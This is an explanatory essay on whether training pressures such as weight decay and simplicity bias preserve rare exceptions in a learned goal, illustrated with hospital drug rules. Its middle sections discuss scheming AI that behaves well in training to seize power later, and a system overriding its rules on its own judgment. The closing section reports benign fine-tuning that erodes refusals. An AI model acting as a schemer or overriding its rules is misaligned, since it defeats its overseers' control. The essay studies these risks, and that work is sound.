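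Specialised rules face another threat, because advice for one kind of task can be harmful in another. *RIZZ* (2026) describes a later system that addresses this. ACE builds one list for a whole agent or subject, while *RIZZ* keeps a global list and separate lists for particular branches and families of tasks. A rule should enter the global list only if evidence from several branches supports it. The hospital's recall rule could then stay in a list of its own, where it would not compete with everyday rules for space. But it would help only if the system recognised a recall and chose the right list.

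## Which of these pressures act on neural networks in training

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce the loss, a measure of its error on the training data. Gradient descent does this in small steps. At each step, the system takes a random batch of examples and calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss on that batch. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of these changes. Choosing batches at random makes the steps noisy, but each step is still calculated to reduce the loss, whereas mutations occur without regard to whether they help. Training also adjusts a single network rather than selecting among competing networks that reproduce.

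These differences rule out several causes of growth in evolved programs:

| GP mechanism | What it needs | Does training supply it? | Nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection by inactive code | A fixed number of changes per program, so that padding can absorb them | No, each step can change every parameter | Solutions that work almost as well when their parameters shift |
| Drift | Many neutral changes, and more long programs than short ones | Partly: neutral changes are plentiful, but size is fixed | Movement among settings with equal loss |
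| Removal bias | Swaps between branches of unequal size | No | None |
| Modification depth | Changes at one point, which do less harm deeper down | No, each step changes all layers | None |
| Crossover bias | Crossover that keeps making tiny, unfit programs | No | None |
| Parsimony pressure | A penalty on size | Yes, if developers add one | Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters |

Developers fix the number of parameters before training starts, so a network cannot literally bloat. New models are larger than old ones because developers make them larger. Training can, however, change how much of the network a solution uses.

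When size is fixed, the counting argument behind drift favours simple behaviour instead of long programs, because a simple function leaves more of the network free to vary. The essay *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* makes the same argument about programs padded with dead code. One objection in reply is that programs for complex functions can carry dead code too. But this removes the advantage of simple functions only if programs can be any length, and a network has a fixed number of parameters.

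### Measuring how exposed a solution is

In genetic programming, code that has no effect protects the rest of a program if the program undergoes a fixed number of changes, but not if each node has its own chance of mutating. Neural network training resembles the second case, so idle parameters do not protect active ones. A solution can still be less vulnerable to damage if its loss rises only slightly when its parameters shift.

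Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this exposure. Take all the parameter settings near a solution whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks roughly as:

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost as well, which is what degeneracy amounts to. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, illustrate this with models that have two parameters:

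| Solution | λ | Volume left when ε falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Both parameters matter independently | 1 | 1% |
| One parameter has no effect | 1/2 | 10% |
| A more degenerate solution | 1/4 | 32% |

Each parameter that matters independently adds 1/2 to λ. Idle parameters add nothing, so they carry no penalty, but they also provide no protection.

The learning coefficient matters most in Bayesian learning, which spreads belief over all parameter settings according to how well they fit the data. With n examples, the belief in the region around a solution depends on a quantity called the free energy:

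free energy ≈ n × L + λ × log n

L is the average loss per example, and a region with lower free energy gets more belief. If two solutions fit equally well but one has a λ lower by 1, its region gets roughly n times as much belief.

The formula also implies that an exception that lowers the average loss by g and raises λ by Δλ is favoured only if n × g > Δλ × log n. Suppose the hospital's rule for releasing recalled stock on a doctor's signature lowers the loss by 2 whenever it applies. It applies in 0.5 per cent of cases, so g is 0.01. If the rule raises λ by 5, it is favoured only with more than about 4,200 examples. As with minimum description length in GP, the condition becomes easier to meet as data accumulate.

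### When a longer program is the simpler one

A program can lower its λ by correcting errors as well as by being short. Murfet and Troiani (2026) prove this in *Programs as Singularities* for programs that run on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer. In their model, a single machine reads the program from a tape and runs it, sometimes misreading an entry. The model's parameters are the probabilities of each misreading, and an ordinary program is the point where they are all zero.

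The proof uses the squared probability of a wrong output, which behaves like the loss near a correct program. Let w be the chance of a misreading. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the chance of a wrong output is proportional to w, and the loss to w². If the program can correct any single misreading, it takes at least two to spoil the output, so the chance of a wrong output is proportional to w², and the loss to w⁴. Ignoring constants, keeping the loss below 10⁻⁸ requires w to be under 0.0001 without correction, but only under 0.01 with it.

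For a program that can correct up to C misreadings, when d kinds of misreading are possible, the result is:

λ ≤ d / (2 × (C + 1))

Suppose 36 kinds of misreading are possible. A short program uses 20 entries that each matter independently, so its λ is 10. A longer program uses all 36 entries but still works after any single misreading, so its λ is at most 9. With 10,000 examples, Bayesian learning would favour the longer program by a factor of about 10,000, if the smaller terms the formula leaves out don't change the result.

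The bound holds only for a restricted set of misreadings. If any entry can be misread, an error in the last step can change the output with no later step to correct it, and Murfet and Troiani make no claim about that case. Noise can also affect the code that does the correcting. The values of λ also depend on the machine that runs the program, much as description length depends on the available instructions.

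One worked example is a program that reports whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. It has 30 possible misreadings. On six strings of one or two letters, with two steps of running time, only six of the misreadings can change the output by themselves. Some of those six have overlapping effects, and to second order the loss rises in only four of the 30 directions. Several of the program's entries cover situations that never arise in the tests, such as starting on a blank square, so much of this robustness does not come from error correction.

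The same applies to the recall clause if training includes no recalls. The parameters that implement it are unused and do not raise λ, so keeping the clause carries no penalty. But few of the parameter settings with the same loss include it, as with untested exceptions in evolved programs.

Urdshals and colleagues connect λ to minimum description length. In their scheme, a model that occupies a large volume of parameter space has a short description because its parameters need little precision. They prove that the total description is about λ log n longer than the ideal encoding of the data. By a related approximation, if λ is 10 and the loss may rise by 1/1,024, storing the parameters takes about 100 bits in total, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a million.

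They tested the connection on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by rounding the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of distinct values the parameters needed rose linearly with the estimated λ. Both increased during training, so these models became more complex as they learned. The estimates of λ are sensitive to the method's settings, and nobody knows the true values for large models. The loss is also an average, so the rounded models could have lost rare rules without the loss rising by more than 0.5.

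### Backup components in language models

If training favours error correction, trained networks should contain it. The best-known candidate is in GPT-2-small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling all three reduces the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Disabling the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

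In the intact model, a fully dormant backup can look exactly like a useless component, so Gong and colleagues rank components by how much their importance grows after the main heads are removed. Gradient descent includes no such test, and because a dormant backup doesn't affect the loss, training on the loss does nothing to build or maintain it.

Dropout rewards backups directly, because it disables random parts of a network during training. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that layers compensate for disabled ones even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of backups.

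The backup heads may instead survive because they serve other functions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, note that GPT-2's backup heads do the name copying themselves in other kinds of text. They suggest that many components do only what earlier ones have not, so a later head copies the name only if no earlier head has. Ostrowski's unrewarded functions survived in a similar way, by sharing instructions with a rewarded one. This explanation doesn't fit every head, since some with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, seem to have no backup.

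Some of the apparent repair occurs without backups. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of it to a normalisation step that divides the network's internal signal by its overall size. Removing one component usually makes the signal smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Other repair comes from components that normally cancel part of an earlier component's output. If a head adds 1 to the score for a word and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. In the name-copying task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the repair to two heads that cancel earlier output in this way.

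Cancellation is also common when nothing has been disabled. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers partly reverse what the previous layer added in five of seven model families. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened later despite weight decay, so it is probably useful. However, it corrects a layer's ordinary output rather than damage to parameters. It is also missing from GPT-2, so it cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

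These experiments show that networks tolerate damage, but not that training favoured them because they do. The experiments also disable whole components, while λ describes the effect of small parameter changes.

### Gradient descent and idle parameters

Results about Bayesian learning may not apply to gradient descent, which follows one path from one starting point and may never reach the region that Bayesian learning favours. The two methods gave similar results in the small networks discussed earlier, but this does not show that they do so in large ones.

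Bayesian learning and gradient descent differ most clearly on idle parameters. Bayesian learning spreads belief over all the values an idle parameter could take, while gradient descent leaves the parameter where it is because changing it would not affect the loss. If a network had learned the recall clause in an earlier stage of training and the clause had its own parameters, plain gradient descent would preserve it indefinitely, whereas mutation would slowly destroy it. But parameters often serve several purposes, so updates for other tasks could still damage the clause.

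### Weight decay as parsimony pressure

Weight decay removes this safety, because it shrinks parameters that the data do not support. It adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the data + α × ½ × (sum of the squared parameters)

The square root of that sum is the parameter norm, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, every parameter shrinks by a fraction equal to the learning rate times α, in addition to any change from the training data. With a learning rate of 0.001 and an α of 0.1, a parameter that gets no other updates loses half its value in about 6,900 steps. If the recall clause depends on three layers of such parameters whose effects multiply, its output falls to an eighth of its original size in that time.

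GP's usual penalty counts nodes, while weight decay penalizes the size of parameters, so the two affect rare clauses differently. Suppose each clause of the hospital's rules chooses between two actions and has its own parameters. A clause with a single parameter w makes the right choice with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). If it applies in a share q of cases, the data push w up with force q / (1 + e^w), and weight decay pulls it down with force α × w. The pull vanishes as w approaches zero, so a clause with any support in the data keeps some strength.

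If the clause depends on two parameters multiplied together, the cheapest way to reach a product of w costs α × w. The pull is then a constant α, like GP's fixed price per node. The data push with a force of at most q/2, so the clause disappears entirely if q/2 is less than α. With α at 0.01, the probability of the right choice settles at:

| Clause | Share of cases | One parameter | Two parameters multiplied |
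|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder low stock | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Quarantine recalled stock | 5% | 76% | 80% |
| Release recalled stock if a doctor signs | 0.5% | 56% | 50% |
| Any clause that training never tests | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A probability of 50 per cent means that the clause has no effect. Weight decay can therefore weaken a rare exception without deleting it. Whether it deletes the exception depends partly on how many layers the exception needs. The numbers would differ in a large network, because clauses share parameters and common training methods rescale each parameter's gradient.

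### A memorised solution against a general one

Weight decay also affects which of two solutions a network uses when both fit the training data. The clearest evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then generalises after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that two circuits compete, one that stores the training examples and one that computes the general rule. The general circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning that it gives equally confident answers with a smaller parameter norm. Once the network has learned the general circuit, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit.

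The number of training examples determines which circuit needs less norm. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so the norm it needs rises with the size of the dataset, while the norm the general circuit needs stays the same. If memorising took 0.1 units of norm per example and the general rule took 200 in total, the two would need the same norm at 2,000 examples. Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113, in which a sum starts again from 0 on reaching 113. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed more norm as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the general rule did not.

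The theory also predicted two effects that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported:

- **Ungrokking.** They trained networks on every possible sum until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training on a subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums collapsed to near zero, although no example contradicted the rule.
- **Semi-grokking.** When the two circuits cost about the same, a network might use a mixture. Of 200 runs near the break-even point, at least six ended with clearly middling accuracy on new sums.

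The strength of weight decay, α, did not affect the subset size at which ungrokking began, as the theory predicted. Changing α scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor, so it does not affect which one has the lower penalty. The value of α matters more when a structure improves the fit, as with the hospital clauses, because training must then balance fit against norm.

If the same reasoning applies to the hospital's system, it might memorise three batch numbers if its training data contained only three recalls, but learn a general test for recalls if the data contained three thousand. Later training with few recalls could turn the general test back into a list of remembered cases.

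Later work has supported parts of this account and complicated others. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) analysed 297 runs that grokked and found that the time to generalise was proportional to weight decay raised to the power −0.64, so ten times as much weight decay cut the time by about 77 per cent. The time depended even more steeply on the share of possible examples used in training. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), stronger weight decay clearly sped up grokking with two training methods, AdamW and Muon, but not with Adam.

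Predictions based on a race between the memorising and generalising solutions have done less well. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compared the onset of grokking with the point where the measured times for memorising and generalising cross. When weight decay varied, that point predicted the onset no better than the task and weight decay alone, though only 19 cases were usable.

Grokking can also happen without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised without it while their parameter norm kept rising, and presents this as evidence against the efficiency account. The result does show that grokking does not require a falling norm. But without weight decay, more confident answers keep lowering the loss, so the norm would rise whichever circuit was more efficient. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that their explanation was incomplete,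 and suggested that gradient descent has other tendencies that favour the general solution.

Degeneracy may be one of these pressures. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives λ for memorising and general solutions in small networks, and finds that estimates of λ track the onset of generalisation during training. The evidence is correlational, and the argument for why training should favour a lower λ is again Bayesian.

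Large models are also more complicated than these examples. Varma and colleagues expect them to contain many circuits that differ in efficiency, learning speed and what they contribute, so a model may shift gradually from memorising cases to using a general rule. Research on narrow and general solutions in fine-tuned language models tests this idea in a more realistic setting.

### Which structures each pressure keeps

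The pressures agree about rules that training tests often, but treat other structures differently:

| Structure | Preference for low λ | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that training tests often | Keeps it | Keeps it nearly intact |
| Rare exception that training does test | Keeps it once there are enough examples | Weakens it, and deletes it if the support is too small |
| Untested exception with its own parameters | Costs nothing to keep, but has no protection | Erases it gradually |
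| Untested exception that shares parameters with a tested rule | Protects the shared part | Erases the rest |
| List of memorised cases | Keeps it while it is less complex than the general rule | Keeps it while it needs less norm than the general rule |
| Extra code that corrects errors | Can favour it | Charges for its parameters |

The pressures can conflict over redundancy. Error correction can lower λ, but the extra parameters may raise the norm. In Varma and colleagues' simplified model, multiplying every parameter in a k-layer circuit by a factor multiplies its output by the kth power of that factor. Two half-strength copies of a one-layer circuit therefore have half the total squared norm of a single full-strength one. With two layers the totals are equal, and with three the copies' total is 26 per cent higher. Weight decay would thus tend to spread a shallow rule over several copies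 but concentrate a deeper one in a single circuit, which damage could more easily destroy.

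## Whether pressure for simplicity reaches the content of a goal

Simplicity bias and weight decay act on a whole network, but the part that encodes a goal may be tiny. Whether they simplify the goal depends on two things researchers disagree about: how many parameters the goal's details take up, and whether a simpler goal would score as well in training.

### The argument for simple goals

Training selects for behavior, so a system's objective can differ from the one its designers rewarded. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically in those mazes. Their behavior differs only when a door is blue or something other than a door is red.

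Hubinger and colleagues argue that simplicity could determine which of these objectives a system learns. A list of every turn through a long maze is longer than a general procedure for finding paths, so a bias towards short descriptions can favour a system that searches for plans, even if training includes only one maze. Such a system needs an objective to judge its plans by, and the same bias applies to that objective. Many objectives besides the intended one usually fit the training data, and some are probably simpler.

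To make humans directly value spreading their genes, evolution would have had to build in a model of DNA, which early humans could not observe. Food and pain are easier to specify because they are closely connected to the senses.

Pressure for fast computation can instead add parts to a goal. A child who valued only the spread of its genes would have to work out why a stubbed toe matters, and a separate aversion to pain makes that calculation unnecessary.

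In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) extends the argument to systems that fully understand what their training rewards. One such system has the training objective built in, so its description must include the whole objective. Another has a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever a certain part of its knowledge describes, such as what its developers want. A third could want something unrelated, such as gold coins in the distant future, and behave well only because training would otherwise change it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a system a schemer if it behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

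Hubinger divides each system into a world model (its knowledge of how things work), a planning procedure and an objective. All of them need roughly the same world model and planning procedure, so he compares only the objectives. A built-in objective gets longer as the training objective becomes more complex, and a pointer may too. A schemer can have the simplest possible long-term objective whatever the training objective is, so it has the advantage in simplicity when the training objective is complex. But a schemer is slower, because it has to work out on each task that behaving well serves its objective.

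A schemer's goal is much like an untested clause. The goal makes little difference to the schemer's behaviour in training, so selection hardly acts on it. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to change only through random drift and any penalty on description length or computing time.

### Counting goals

Hubinger also makes a counting argument that schemers account for most of the possibilities, because few goals match the training objective while almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer.

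Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalise. They cite an experiment in which a network was trained on 992 four-digit addition problems out of a possible 100 million. Almost all the functions that fit the training data fail on other sums, yet the network generalised. In another experiment they describe, ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data, but nearby parameter settings did little better than guessing, although they fitted the training data almost perfectly. Counting gives the wrong answer in these cases because training finds some of the functions that fit the data more often than others.

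The count also depends on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the line. A rule with ten clauses raises the same problem. If every combination of surviving clauses is equally likely, the chance that all ten survive is 1 in 1,024. If every number of survivors from zero to ten is equally likely, the chance is 1 in 11.

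The essay's author gives counting arguments some weight, but gives them less weight the further they are from how training works. One commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of all goals under almost any way of listing them. The author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection can produce legs without much difficulty.

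In comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, defenders of counting arguments said that the count should weight each goal by its simplicity. This version does not imply that networks fail to generalise, because simplicity also helps to explain why they generalise. Belrose and Pope had also parodied the simplicity argument by describing a network that gives the same answer to every question outside its training set because that is simpler than adding. The parody does not refute the argument, because such a network would also have to store the 992 training answers and recognise their questions, which probably takes a longer description than the rule for addition.

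Another comment suggests that a bias towards short descriptions need not produce simple goals. Defining the goal as whatever happens to be in memory takes a shorter description than defining it as helpfulness. The resulting goal could be long and intricate, with details determined by chance rather than by the designers.

### What counts as simple

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". Re-writing simplicity measures how short the program would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so it depends on the language. Parameter simplicity measures how few parameters the network itself uses for the algorithm.

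He calls a third meaning trivial simplicity, in which "simpler" just means "more probable to begin with". "The murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it covers more suspects. If schemers are simpler only in this sense, simplicity is no reason to expect them, because calling them simple already assumes they are likely.

Carlsmith concentrates on parameter simplicity because it gives a concrete reason why training might favour a simple goal. A goal that takes up fewer parameters leaves more of them free to raise the score in other ways. He is more cautious about applying general simplicity bias to goals. A bias towards simple beliefs may help a network because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but a simple goal has no such advantage unless there are objective facts about what to value.

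### The price of a concept and of a pointer

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a network needs to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts of that complexity, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. The average concept then takes at most:

0.01 × 1,000,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters

A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most 999,999, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

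Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty if its trainers reward honesty. The saving therefore depends on how many extra parameters it takes to turn a known concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to represent, but once a system has both concepts, pursuing one need not take more parameters than pursuing the other.

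His second estimate treats the goal as a pointer into a list of concepts. If the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about a quadrillion, a 50-bit address can identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing at the intended goal takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing at the simplest one, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. The estimate assumes that the intended goal's address is about average in length, but an efficient code would give some concepts shorter addresses and others longer ones.

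Removing fifty parameters frees almost no capacity for other tasks, so on this account there is very little parsimony pressure on a goal's content. If the intended goal improves the score even slightly, that improvement should outweigh the benefit of the freed capacity.

But a goal's complexity could greatly affect its probability even if the goal takes up only a small share of the model's capacity. If each extra bit halved a goal's probability, as it roughly did for functions in Mingard and colleagues' small networks, a goal that took 50 more bits would be about a quadrillion times less likely than a simpler one that fitted the data equally well. Nobody has measured how complexity affects the probability of goals in large models.

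Training data can reverse even that disadvantage. If the intended goal makes the rewarded action in a training case twice as likely as the simpler goal does, that case cancels one bit of the disadvantage, so fifty such cases would cancel all of it.

A competent schemer leaves no such cases, because it also chooses the rewarded action. Its advantage in simplicity would then depend on whether scheming needs extra parameters. Carlsmith points out that reasoning about training, and about when to stop cooperating, might need some. If that reasoning took more than 50 parameters, the schemer would no longer be simpler.

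Weight decay also shrinks the weights that encode a small goal as fast as those that encode a large one, so a 50-parameter pointer lasts only if the training data keep reinforcing it.

If simplicity determined the goal regardless of how training proceeded, a schemer should end up with the simplest long-term goal available. Carlsmith imagines a system that was trained to collect gold coins but wants to maximise hydrogen, because that goal happens to be the simplest. He doubts such predictions, and common accounts of scheming assume goals more closely related to the training. Perhaps training makes the concepts it involves easier to turn into goals, but that would also apply to the intended goal and so reduce the schemer's advantage.

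### A rule with ten clauses

Suppose the hospital's drug rules grow to ten clauses, several of them exceptions to others. Each clause names a condition and an action, so the rule uses 20 concepts. On Carlsmith's figures, each concept takes up to a million parameters to build and about 50 to point at. Recording which other clause a clause modifies, if any, takes about four more. The size of the goal then depends on what the system already knows:

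| How the system encodes the goal | Parameters in the goal | Saved by deleting one clause |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, building all 20 concepts | Up to 20 million | Up to 2 million |
| As ten clauses that point to known concepts | About 1,040 | About 104 |
| As one pointer to the whole rule, which it already knows | About 50 | Nothing |

Under parsimony pressure, the quarantine clause survives only if the 0.2 points it adds exceed the total penalty on its parameters. If the system has to build the concepts from scratch, the penalty must be below 0.0000001 points per parameter. If the clause can point to concepts the system already has, it survives penalties of up to about 0.0019 points per parameter, roughly 19,000 times higher.

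If the goal is encoded as a single pointer, removing an exception would make it longer. The system would have to encode "the hospital's drug rules, except clause 7", which takes the original pointer plus at least four parameters to identify the clause. Pressure for simplicity would then favour the complete rules over the rules without clause 7. It might still favour a different concept with a shorter address, such as "keep the shelves full", but that would save fewer than 50 parameters.

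The pointer also protects clauses that the hospital's tasks never test, as long as the world model keeps them. A language model that learns to predict hospital documents needs to know the recall clause, even if no recall occurs in its later training. If the model later forgot the clause, its goal would lose the clause too, even though the pointer had not changed.

### Pointing at the right thing

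The single pointer works only if it identifies the right concept. In Hubinger's analogy, a system that has to learn a pointer is like a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but a duckling raised by humans may follow a person. He expects training to need many corrections before a pointer picks out the right thing in every situation.

For the hospital, the pointer could lead to the written rules, to whatever the head pharmacist approves, or to what staff usually do. On most days all three give the same instructions, and their addresses may be about equally long, so simplicity doesn't help choose between them. Only cases where the instructions differ can help.

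Hubinger and colleagues argue that ruling out every simpler objective becomes exponentially harder as the intended objective gets longer, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible alternatives. But a well-chosen test can rule out many alternatives at once. The ten-clause rule has 1,023 versions with at least one clause missing, and ten test cases that each depend on a different clause would rule out all of them.

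An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, cited in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, suggests that a few such cases can be enough. A system trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. However, a coin is a much simpler target than a set of exceptions, and designers cannot include a case they have not thought of.

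### Where the estimates could fail

Carlsmith says the estimate of 50 parameters is only a rough guide. Nobody knows how a large model would turn a concept into a goal, so some concepts might need more adjustment than others for reasons unrelated to the length of their addresses. A concept the model already uses to choose actions might need very little adjustment, while one it uses only to predict text might need new connections to the model's planning.

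The estimate also assumes that the system already has the concept. If the hospital invents a new category of drug, the system has to learn it, and a clause that depends on it could require up to a million parameters instead of about 100. That is still a tiny share of a trillion-parameter model, but if the category seldom affects the score during training, the system may never learn it.

The most serious doubt is whether training would produce a goal slot, a separate place in a system where a pointer could be stored. Belrose and Pope argue that this is unlikely, because a system with an interchangeable goal has to keep information that might be useful for some other goal and cannot take full advantage of shortcuts that suit its current goal. They add that training a whole network for a particular task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable parts.

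Even a system with a simple, explicit objective might not behave as that objective suggests. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The chosen plan depends on both the proposals and the classifier. If the model proposes a very large number of plans, they expect the system to find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating.

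### Values that become systematic

A goal could also lose its exceptions because a general principle replaces them. In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) describes how an agent can come to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it increases welfare, and start lying whenever that is useful.

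The hospital's system might replace its ten clauses with "protect patients". Most of the clauses would still follow from that principle, so the system would behave almost the same on ordinary days. But the requirement for a doctor's signature would become only a means of protecting patients, and the system might release recalled stock without a signature if it judged that a patient would benefit.

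Ngo describes conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values, as opposing the pressure for simplicity. Gradient descent is one source of conservatism because it changes a network gradually. Ngo also expects early AI systems with human-level general abilities to be more conservative than people, because brains have tighter limits on size and data than artificial networks and so have more need to simplify.

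Like Carlsmith, Ngo argues that a value's simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already has. "Maximising human flourishing" might therefore be almost as simple for an advanced system as a goal humans would find absurd.

Simplification can also make a value narrower, which Ngo calls value concretisation. If a system that values acquiring resources trains only in environments where money is the only resource, it might come to value money alone. He adds that if all but one of a system's values merge into a single principle, the remaining value will be disproportionately complex and may disappear. An exception that fits no general principle would be especially vulnerable to being lost this way.

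A commenter objected that an agent with several values has no reason to replace them with one simpler value, since it could use the general principle as a quick guide and keep checking the result against its original values. Ngo answered that the original values often conflict or fail to cover a case, and that a broader principle settles these cases.

Another commenter pointed out that an agent could settle a conflict by adding a special case, such as "in this situation, the first rule wins". The commenter compared this to chess, where experts' rules become more detailed and gain exceptions with practice. Conflict between values can therefore make a goal either simpler or more complex. Ngo agrees that his account is very speculative, and his evidence comes mostly from human morality and the history of science.

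### Goals as many separate dispositions

Some researchers doubt that a trained system has a single goal that could be simplified. Belrose and Pope expect it to learn many heuristics that are active in particular contexts, and regard a goal as a description that people apply to the resulting behaviour. A related view holds that the system contains "shards", separate parts that each encode a motivation and together determine what the system pursues. The goals of the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied varied with context, which fits this view fairly well.

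On this view, the hospital's system would have something like ten habits, such as quarantining stock when it sees a recall notice. No single pointer would preserve them all, so each habit would survive only if it were useful enough to justify the parameters it takes up. The doctor's exception would again be among the first to disappear.

Separate habits would also make it harder for a general principle to replace all the clauses at once. Ngo is sympathetic to the shard view but thinks it understates this danger, because shards could form coalitions that leave others with almost no power. The habit of asking for a doctor's signature might then remain in the network but be overridden whenever it conflicted with the habits that serve patients directly.

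## How trained-in goals change in language models

Developers train chat models to do what users ask, except when a request is harmful. Later training often includes no harmful requests, so it doesn't test this exception. Researchers can check whether the model has kept the exception by counting how many harmful requests it still refuses after that training.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

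Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to prepare it for a particular job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless datasets such as Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Both models were less safe afterwards when tested on 330 harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might have lost the effects of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against it.

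Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The type of training data mattered a great deal, as the results for the seven main models show:

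| Training data | Versions with weaker refusals | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | Median of 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | Median of 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | Median of 15 points |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 3 of 21 | 23 to 35 points in one model, little in the rest |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | Little |

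Random drift explains this pattern poorly. Every version in the table went through 200 training steps on 1,600 examples, so drift should have done roughly similar damage regardless of the data used.

Parsimony pressure could have had little effect in these runs. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of new ones, so weight decay could not shrink the originals. Cao and colleagues also trained every parameter of two models. Even a weight decay setting of 0.1 would shrink a parameter by only 0.04 per cent over 200 steps at their learning rate of 0.00002. Yet those models ended up complying with 41 to 84 per cent of harmful requests.

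Part of the explanation is that this data did not test refusals, so a model that had lost them would have scored just as well. But the maths and medical questions did not test refusals either, and training on them left refusals mostly intact. The difference may be that general instructions train a model to start answering whatever the user asks, which directly opposes starting with a refusal. If so, the closest biological parallel is selection for losing a function, rather than damage building up in an unused one. Cao and colleagues did not establish why only some training data weakens refusals.

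Fine-tuning on maths problems is not reliably safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, however, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its refusals after fine-tuning on the same data. Different training settings or safety tests could explain the difference.

### What remains when refusals weaken

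A model that stops refusing might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but respond differently. To tell these possibilities apart, Cao and colleagues used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. They fitted the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

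They took readings at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer begins. They measured separation by dividing the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests by the spread of the scores. At the last token of the request, separation in every fine-tuned version was between 97 and 113 per cent of its original value. This included a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests, up from 24.3 per cent before fine-tuning.

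Just before the answer, however, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 per cent of the original separation, compared with 87 per cent for the others. The requests that a model then complied with had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

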